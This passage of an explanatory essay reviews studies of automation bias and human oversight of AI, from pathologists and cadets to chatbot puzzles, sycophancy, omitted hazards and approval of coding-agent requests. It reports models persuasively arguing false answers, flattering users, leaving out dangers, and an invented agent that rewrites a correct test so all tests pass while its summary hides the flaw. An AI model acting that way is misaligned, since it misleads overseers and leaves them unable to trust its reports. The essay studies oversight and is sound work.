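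Some of the overturned judgements may have had little to do with the AI. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will often give slightly different answers, and a slight difference could make a correct estimate incorrect. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, because experts moved further towards the AI when they were rushed. Researchers often describe such movement with the weight of advice:

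weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Weighting the two about equally is reasonable when the advice comes from an equally good and independent source, but it becomes a problem when experts give the AI's wrong estimates as much weight as its right ones.

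Experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. A hospital that asked its pathologists how sure they were of an AI-assisted diagnosis could therefore mistake reliance on the AI for good judgement.

### Cadets and civilians

Military officers have more reason than most people to worry about following a bad recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a test that two of the three researchers had previously given to the public in nine countries. For comparison, they selected 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

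Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shapes of its wings and tail. After they answered, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, all the features they needed were visible, so they could check the recommendation themselves.

On these easier aircraft, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. Those trials include the roughly half in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

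Even this second pair of figures includes people whose first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers were about as accurate in the experiment, wrong advice overturned roughly 35% of the public's correct answers and 11% of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. The cadets' rate of following wrong advice is therefore 4%, 8% or about 11%, depending on the denominator.

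The public's behaviour may not be a bias. Their practice score was 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer her own answer to a recommendation. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the researchers' statistical model, so lack of skill may not explain the difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI make officers better at judging when to trust it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were more likely to be studying science or engineering. They also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Any of these differences might have contributed to the cadets' results. The cadets were future officers doing a classroom exercise for a little course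 credit, so their results may not hold for an experienced officer in combat.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In the heart-sound, diagnosis and pathology experiments, participants believed that all the wrong advice came from an AI. Someone could object that we learn little about AI in particular from this, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor might also adopt a wrong diagnosis from a colleague's notes, and a textbook with three planted errors might have lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores just as much. If so, the term "automation bias" would be misleading, because the same problem would occur with advice from any source.

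An unassisted baseline can show that advice caused mistakes, but not that its source mattered. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and another study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. This difference is weak evidence that people are especially drawn to advice from machines, because the tasks and the quality of the advice also differed.

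A better test gives people identical advice and changes only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 attributed to either a colleague or an algorithm. They then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh, while others saw one with a single correct answer, so a fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

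| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, labelling it as an algorithm's rather than a colleague's made teachers' own marks less fair. The algorithm label widened the gap between their marks and a fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. The study supports the idea that people sometimes defer to a machine more than to a person.

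But the averages also support the objection. The suggested mark was wrong by three points, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark. The machine label added only a fraction of a point to this much larger error. We can't attribute all of that error to the suggestion, because Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the exercise without one, and some teachers may have given credit for effort. Still, most teachers missed the fair mark for reasons that did not depend on believing a machine was involved.

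For the lenient mark, the labels made no significant difference. The confidence interval runs from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a separate analysis of all the teachers together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. Goulas and colleagues write in their introduction that scepticism about the AI led teachers to "fully close the gap" when it was too lenient. Their averages contradict this, since those teachers were still 1.81 points away.

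It is less clear why a harsh mark from a machine would be more convincing. The researchers propose that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence, and that perceived competence explains about 73% of the label's effect. Yet teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations. They gave these ratings only after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

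The aircraft experiment gave each participant some recommendations labelled as coming from an AI and others labelled as coming from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases with the AI label and 6.1% with the human label. For the young members of the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the full sample of about 9,000 adults from the earlier survey, the label made a significant difference, which suggests that the effect is real but takes a large sample to detect.

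Cadets responded much more to a description of how well tested the source was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement. It would be in ordinary life, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. A reassuring description could mislead a cadet about a human analyst as easily as about an AI.

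*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) makes a similar comparison for persuasion, where there is no right answer to check. In its experiment, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages changed readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels had no effect on this, even though most participants believed them, according to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026). Agreeing with an argument is different from failing to check a fact, so this is only indirect evidence about oversight, but it suggests that telling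 people an AI was involved will not by itself make them more critical.

Together, these experiments support much of the objection. People make similar mistakes when the advice comes from a person, and under some conditions they make modestly more when it is labeled as coming from a machine. This fits Skitka's written scenarios, in which students showed no general preference for a computer over ordinary gauges.

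The label experiments leave out two things, however. One is the omission error, where Skitka found one of the largest effects of an automated aid. Participants in the label experiments always received a recommendation or message and had to decide what to make of it, so none of the experiments tested whether people relax more when a computer is monitoring the gauges than when a colleague is.

They also remove most of the practical differences between people and machines, because the advice has to be identical. A colleague who misreads 03/05 as 5 March will do so only on the claims she handles, but if the insurer's software has the same fault, it will misread every such date in every office. A claims officer can also ask a colleague how sure she is or why she thinks a claim is suspicious, whereas a score of 82 comes with neither a confidence level nor a reason. Even if people were as credulous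 towards colleagues as towards computers, a faulty program could therefore cause far more wrong decisions than a careless colleague. The objection is about psychology, so an organisation could accept it and still need special precautions for its software.

### Refusing good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when there is evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The 75% figure does not measure how often people reject advice.

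The heart-sound participants both rejected correct AI verdicts and accepted wrong ones. In the first block, the AI was right about nine of the ten sounds, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 90%. Participants averaged 81%, or nearly two mistakes in ten. At most one of these mistakes could have come from following the AI's single wrong verdict, so participants must have rejected between 9% and 21% of its correct verdicts. By the last block, they were accepting about 42% of its wrong verdicts.

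A hospital that saw only the first block might tell its doctors to trust the AI more, and after the last block it would tell them to trust it less. Neither instruction would help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The epocrates article also describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which working with an AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The first block fits this pattern, but the later ones do not, because in those people were better at the task than the AI and its verdicts still made them less accurate than they were unassisted.

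Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of aversion, with the public rejecting correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that people were far more likely to discount good advice than to follow bad advice, and that military training had not reduced this reluctance.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The percentages are based on all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those, which would mean participants "rejected" correct advice about nine times out of ten. This is probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change when the AI gave the same answer, and seems to have been counted as rejecting its advice. If so, most of the supposed aversion to AI advice may be agreement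 with it. The researchers acknowledge the narrower problem that people may keep their answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

In a third pattern, which researchers call selective adherence, people accept advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it does not. An average rate of following advice can hide this. As an invented example, suppose a benefits office receives 200 wrong fraud warnings, 100 about foreign applicants and 100 about citizens. If officials accept 60 of the warnings about foreigners and 20 of those about citizens, they have followed wrong advice 40% of the time. An office that accepted 40 warnings about each group would have the same overall rate.

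More suspicion of the software might make the first office worse. Its officials might check nearly all the warnings about citizens and still accept most of those about foreigners. The difference would show up only in a comparison of how officials handle similar wrong warnings about each group. Goulas and colleagues varied whether the suggested mark was harsh or lenient, but not what the teachers knew about the student, so their experiment cannot show whether teachers accept a harsh mark more easily for some students than for others. Selective adherence also need not be peculiar to machines, since an official might treat a colleague's suspicions in the same way.

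### What the percentages count

The main results come from quite different measurements:

| Study | Task and sample | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Heart sounds, 48 doctors and final-year students | 58% correct when all the AI's verdicts were wrong | 81% correct when nine in ten were right |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Written cases, 44 physicians | Score of 73.3% with errors planted in half the cases | 84.9% with error-free recommendations |
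| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cells in images, 28 pathology experts | Correct judgements overturned at a rate of about 7% | The same experts' earlier estimates without AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft, 236 cadets | Switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% for 702 young members of the public |
| Goulas and colleagues | Marking an exercise, 677 teachers who saw a harsh mark | 1.58 points from the fair mark with the algorithm label | 1.38 points with the colleague label |

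The figures for doctors and cadets don't show which group follows bad advice more often, because they measure different things. The doctors' 42% is the share of sounds they got wrong, including mistakes they would have made alone, while the cadets' 8.3% is the share of trials in which they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The pathologists' 7% also counts changes of mind, but they were estimating a percentage, sometimes with plenty of time, whereas the cadets had seconds to choose between two answers.

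The physicians' scores include partial credit for good reasoning, so a loss of 14 points does not mean that 14% of their diagnoses changed. The teachers' result is a distance in marks, and converting it to an error rate would require knowing how many of them were far from the fair mark.

The comparisons within each row are more useful, but they also measure different things. The pathologists' earlier estimates help show what the AI changed. The physicians' comparison group shows how the effects of flawed and correct advice differ, while the cadets' shows a difference between populations. Only the teachers' comparison group isolates the effect of the machine label.

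As in the older experiments, the advice was probably wrong far more often than it would be at work. If the cadets' 8.3% switching rate held for a system that gave wrong advice in one of every 100 decisions, they would switch to a wrong answer in about eight of every 10,000.

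## What changes when the system answers in fluent prose?

In most of those experiments, the wrong advice was a single verdict, mark or number, which people could compare with a recording, an image or an exercise. A language model can include the verdict in a written answer that also describes the evidence and gives reasons. The Pakistani physicians who consulted ChatGPT read advice of this kind.

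Suppose the insurer replaces its fraud score with a written summary. The claims officer now reads that a pipe burst on 5 March, four days after the customer's cover began, and that claims so soon after the start of a policy are often fraudulent. The summary recommends that she refer the claim to an investigator. The model has selected facts from the file, interpreted them and used them to support a recommendation. When the officer saw only a score of 82, she knew that she hadn't seen any reasons for it. The summary gives her reasons that would be good if the pipe had burst on 5 March, but that date is wrong.

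The summary doesn't mention the plumber's invoice. On a form, an empty box marked "invoice" would show that something was missing, but this summary reads as smoothly as one for a claim that never had an invoice. However carefully the officer reads it, she can't detect the omission without opening the file, and a well-argued summary gives her less reason to do that.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

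In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how closely people's answers follow a chatbot's. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Their participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

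Participants typed their own answers and could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. In the third, 450 people had it for every puzzle except one, which served as the unassisted baseline. About half of these people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

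| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although people did not open it for nearly half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people find tempting anyway, and people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

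Consulting the chatbot was also reasonable. It was right about half the time, and people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those who did not. If they had behaved the same way with a different chatbot, any chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have raised their average. But their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident in their answers whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

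The bonus and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it. But the bonus and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by 11.7 percentage points without the bonus and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, and an insurer could seldom give its officers feedback straight after a decision.

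In a second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy by a similar amount whether people worked alone or with the chatbot. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with no time limit got 80% of puzzles right when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those with the limit got 71% and 12%.

Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, which they say concerns specific errors. But Mosier and Skitka already define automation bias as a way of deciding rather than an error, so the two ideas overlap more than this suggests. The puzzles were different because there were no gauges to look at, so people could check the chatbot only by working out the answer themselves. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how carefully they read the explanations. Someone who followed the chatbot's reasoning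 closely and found it convincing would have over-relied on it without surrendering in Shaw and Nave's sense.

The same caution applies when the term is used more widely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in how much students retain from math problems as cognitive surrender across a whole population. The decline may well mean that students are doing less of the reasoning themselves, but it does not show how critically they read the answers.

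### A conversation and a bare answer

An experimenter can test what the prose itself contributes by giving some people only the AI's answer and letting others discuss the question with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in one of four experiments on questions about science, logic and probability. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line statement of which answer was correct.

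In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. It argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations for some students, in two of them for others, and in none for the rest. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

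Students who had seen the model get everything right adopted its answer 95% of the time in that last conversation. Those who had seen it get everything wrong still did so 61% of the time. Each student had been especially unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, most of these students had not learned to ignore the model after four failures in a row. It was no less persuasive when arguing for a false answer than for a true one. The students' accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

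Feedback made people much better at telling accurate models from inaccurate ones. Across the experiments, people with feedback followed consistently accurate models 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The heart-sound participants, who also had no feedback, were similarly slow to notice that their AI was failing. People apparently can't judge a model's reliability from how it writes, at least on questions they find difficult.

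Another of the experiments compared language models with other participants acting as advisers. People followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The gap was much larger than in the label experiments, probably because the advice in those was identical. Here each adviser wrote its own arguments, so the models' advantage may have come from those arguments rather than from people's beliefs about machines. A student is also a weaker adviser on physics than an expert would be.

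These results show how persuasive a model can be when someone instructs it to persuade. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but it can still write a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, such as the summary of the flood claim.

### Showing doubt

A developer could try to make people more careful by showing how uncertain the model is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions after being given a written AI answer to each, and four of the AI answers were wrong. The AI answers came with web links, and participants could also search the internet.

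One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning. The fourth saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker shades for words the model had been less likely to generate.

None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly and accepted roughly half or more of the AI's wrong answers. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Word probability is also an odd measure of doubt, because a model may give similar probabilities to "illness" and "disease", a choice that makes no difference to the reader, while giving a high probability to a false dose.

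The diagram of reasoning steps reduced people's confidence in their own answers, but they also checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information, and they opened fewer links, though the paper is inconsistent about how many fewer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, they were judging one model output by another, since the model itself had estimated the uncertainty of each step, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

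Wording may also affect how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid such phrases, because people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes work that traces models' confident wording partly to training on users' preferences.

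A confident answer can also discourage overseers from admitting that they can't tell, even when they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit this, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong, so it is unclear whether the effect is as strong with a system that is usually right. A claims officer who doesn't know might ring the customer before deciding, but a summary that ends with a recommendation makes it easy to skip the call.

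### Links that few people open

Many AI systems now cite web pages or documents, so readers can in principle check the evidence behind an answer. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier research found that sources made people more confident in AI answers, and that checking those sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer but did not eliminate over-reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also describes evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. Citations can therefore make an answer more convincing even to readers who never open them.

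Most people don't open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of Google users. When a results page included an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes for some searches, people clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for features of the search.

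*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which chatbot users opened more sources, but still not many. ChatGPT users had the highest rates, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who saw no uncertainty display clicked on links for about 56% of questions, according to the main analysis.

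These rates differ partly because the tasks differ. Someone who looks up an actor's age has little to lose from a wrong answer, and by the cost model for checking she is right not to click. The medical participants had difficult questions, a search panel beside the answer and researchers watching them. The 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a doctor or claims officer would open a source, but it does show that an organisation cannot count on people to check just because it provides links.

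Links help an officer check what an answer includes, but even opening every link would not show her what it omits. The summary of the flood claim might cite the claim form for the date and the policy for the start of cover. Both would appear to support the summary if she read "03/05" with the month first. The invoice would not be among the links, because the model had not used it. To find such omissions, she needs the full list of documents in the file.

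### Agreeing with the user

A model can also select evidence to suit the person asking. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which people who used a sycophantic model rated its capability and reliability 6% and 8% higher than people who used a less agreeable one. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although they did not vary it experimentally.

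People may also penalise a model for not being agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, while the ordinary assistant averaged 4.26 and 4.41, the highest of the four on both measures. Additional flattery therefore did not increase trust, but a company that chose between the versions by user satisfaction would still have rejected the objective one.

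Ratings of trust are not the same as reliance, since someone can say she trusts a model and still check its answers. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues mathematically that a selective answer can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly about the facts she receives. If a model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and she treats them as a fair sample, she becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

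An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one claim in ten is fraudulent, and every claim file contains ten facts. Three of these facts look suspicious in an honest claim, and six do in a fraudulent one. The officer reads a summary that mentions three facts, all of them suspicious.

If the model had picked the three facts at random, all three would be suspicious in one in 120 honest files and one in six fraudulent files. The summary would then be 20 times as likely for a fraudulent claim, and the officer should raise her estimate of the chance of fraud from 10% to 69%. If she had instead asked, "What looks suspicious about this claim?" and the model had searched for three suspicious facts, it would have found them in every file, so her estimate should stay at 10%. She would read the same three true sentences in both cases, and checking them against the file would not show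 her how the model had chosen them.

The model in this example made no error, because it answered the question. The officer could correct for the selection if she remembered how she had phrased the request, but a colleague who received the summary without the question could not.

### Hazards outside the question

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how much language models leave out when asked a narrow question. He wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. He gave them to four models and asked either for all clinically significant findings or for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

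When Shin asked for everything, all four models reported the danger in nearly every case. When he asked about the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The same models had reported the same dangers when he asked for everything, so the omissions cannot be due to a lack of medical knowledge.

He then gave 24 of the descriptions to three more capable models. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule, though only nine of its answers were usable for this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, even when told to report only the nodule. The omissions are therefore not inevitable, but a hospital would have to test the particular model it used.

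The evidence has some weaknesses. Shin worked alone, the descriptions came from templates, and he used two language models to judge whether each answer mentioned the danger. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models he tested. Haiku's main results stayed the same when he excluded its judgements, but that check did not cover GPT-4o mini's answers.

More importantly, no radiologist read the models' answers in this test, so we can't tell how many would have missed the danger. A radiologist who also looked at the scan might well see it, but someone who read only the answer could not. A thorough work-up of the nodule might even lead her to think the model had examined the whole scan.

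One could object that the models only followed their instructions. Shin replies that people also miss things because of the task they have been given, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. For an overseer, the reason for the omission matters less than whether she knows that the question limited the answer. If a hospital's software writes the question automatically, she may never have seen it.

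Something similar can happen when a model acts rather than answers. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports that models carrying out tasks in a simulated home frequently ignored hazards they had identified when asked directly.

Models can also leave out a warning about the strength of the evidence. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models descriptions of companies in which AI use was associated with better results. None contained enough evidence to show that the AI had caused the improvement. When the request was for an academic assessment, between 92% and 100% of each model's answers included this warning. When it was for practical business advice, only 7% to 18% did. A brief follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in at least 71% of cases for every model.

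Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the companies want their models to behave, but tests like Okumura's are needed to find out whether the models meet those aims. He suggests that the aims can conflict, because developers train models to be helpful as well as honest, and a person who asks for a plan may find a list of doubts unhelpful. His experiment does not test that explanation, since it compared the models' answers and not how developers had trained them. Like Shin's, his study included no human readers. A manager with some training in statistics might supply the missing warning herself, while one without it would have little reason to send the follow-up question.

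## Can people supervise an agent through its reports and approval requests?

The models in Shin's and Okumura's tests only wrote answers. An agent also acts, and its user relies mostly on the agent's own text to learn what it did. The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where every approval and change leaves a record.

### One repair from instruction to merge

Suppose the insurer decides to fix the program that read 03/05 as 5 March. A developer tells a coding agent to make it read the day first. When the agent has finished, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version of the program. A colleague can review it before the merge. In this invented case, her screen and the underlying records differ at every stage:

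| Stage | What the developer sees | What she would find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Reverse the date order in the form reader, then run the tests" | In the code: the program also reads forms from American customers, who write the month first |
| Permission request | A command that installs a date library | In the list of changed files: the installation also updated two other libraries |
| Progress note | "Updating three tests to match the new date order" | In the code changes: one of the three tests was for American forms and had been right |
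| Final summary | "The form reader now reads the day first. All 212 tests pass." | In the test log and the database: the tests pass with the new expected dates, and the flood claim still has the date 5 March |

Everything the agent wrote is true, but the developer could read all of it carefully, approve each step and still merge a change that misreads every American form.

She could not have caught the mistake from the permission request, because the request was for a command and the mistake was in an edit. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the usual arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the agent has to ask before it does something outside those limits. The user can approve the action once, or approve all actions of that type for the session. Such requests can prevent damage, but checking whether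 the code is right is left to the tests and the reviewer.

A summary could help more if it gave reasons that someone can check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." (A merge conflict arises when two people have changed the same lines.) The sentence would read the same whether or not the agent had compared the versions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a reader can open that version and look. Lumbroso also follows a convention that every completion report must name what the agent did not verify. In the insurer's case, a line such as "I did not check dates already in the database" would have pointed to the flood claim. He supports these ideas with a few of his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, not as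 controlled evidence.

### Does supervising weaken the supervisor?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent is hard for more basic reasons than badly written summaries, including how agents are designed. They argue that a user has to pursue her own goal while also approving actions, checking results and foreseeing consequences. The material she needs to do this is long, arrives faster than she can read it and is scattered across plans, reasoning, commands and outputs. Developers build each agent to display its own processing, with little thought for what a person needs to follow it.

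Over prolonged use, people who let agents do the work get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on, the problem that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the problem could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour plans that are easy to skim.

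The paper reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites support the point about design better than the point about prolonged use. In one, experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Either assumption would have let the American forms through. Mitchell and colleagues base the point about prolonged use on developers' own accounts of losing concentration, research on other kinds of automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe no study that followed people supervising agents for months and measured whether they caught fewer errors. The training loop is their own inference, which they label "potential".

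The recommendations need their own evidence, apart from the diagnosis. There are more than a dozen, including grouping related actions for review and rotating overseers between tasks, and most come from research on other systems. Rotation might not help a company even if the whole diagnosis is correct. A company that doubts agents damage anyone's skill might still want to group its approval requests.

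Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Adapting may be harder for these reasons, but we would need usage data to know whether people manage it.

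### What an approval rate can show

Most of the published data come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97% and said this suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion, because most requests may deserve approval, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a careful expert would refuse 20 of them. One user refuses 18 of those 20, along with 12 harmless requests. Another hardly reads the requests and refuses only 1 of the 20, along with 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97%. Approval rates can also be high without boredom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*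 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's optional AI reviewer, which can take the user's place, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it.

Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, which she is better placed than the agent to judge, whereas judging a command may take technical knowledge she lacks. But a rejection does not necessarily mean the plan contained an error, because the user may have changed her mind about what she wanted.

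Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. This isn't necessarily complacency. If the agent is working on a disposable copy of a program, a mistake does little harm and checking every command would waste time, but the same setting would be reckless on a company's live database.

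People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that share grew as they used the agent more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

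That is a reasonable reading, and it counts somewhat against the idea that people only become more passive. But The Decoder considers the increase in interruptions small, and people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it, which would make the experienced users a different group from the new ones. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate also doesn't show how often people interrupted the agent when they should have.

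### One dangerous command

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

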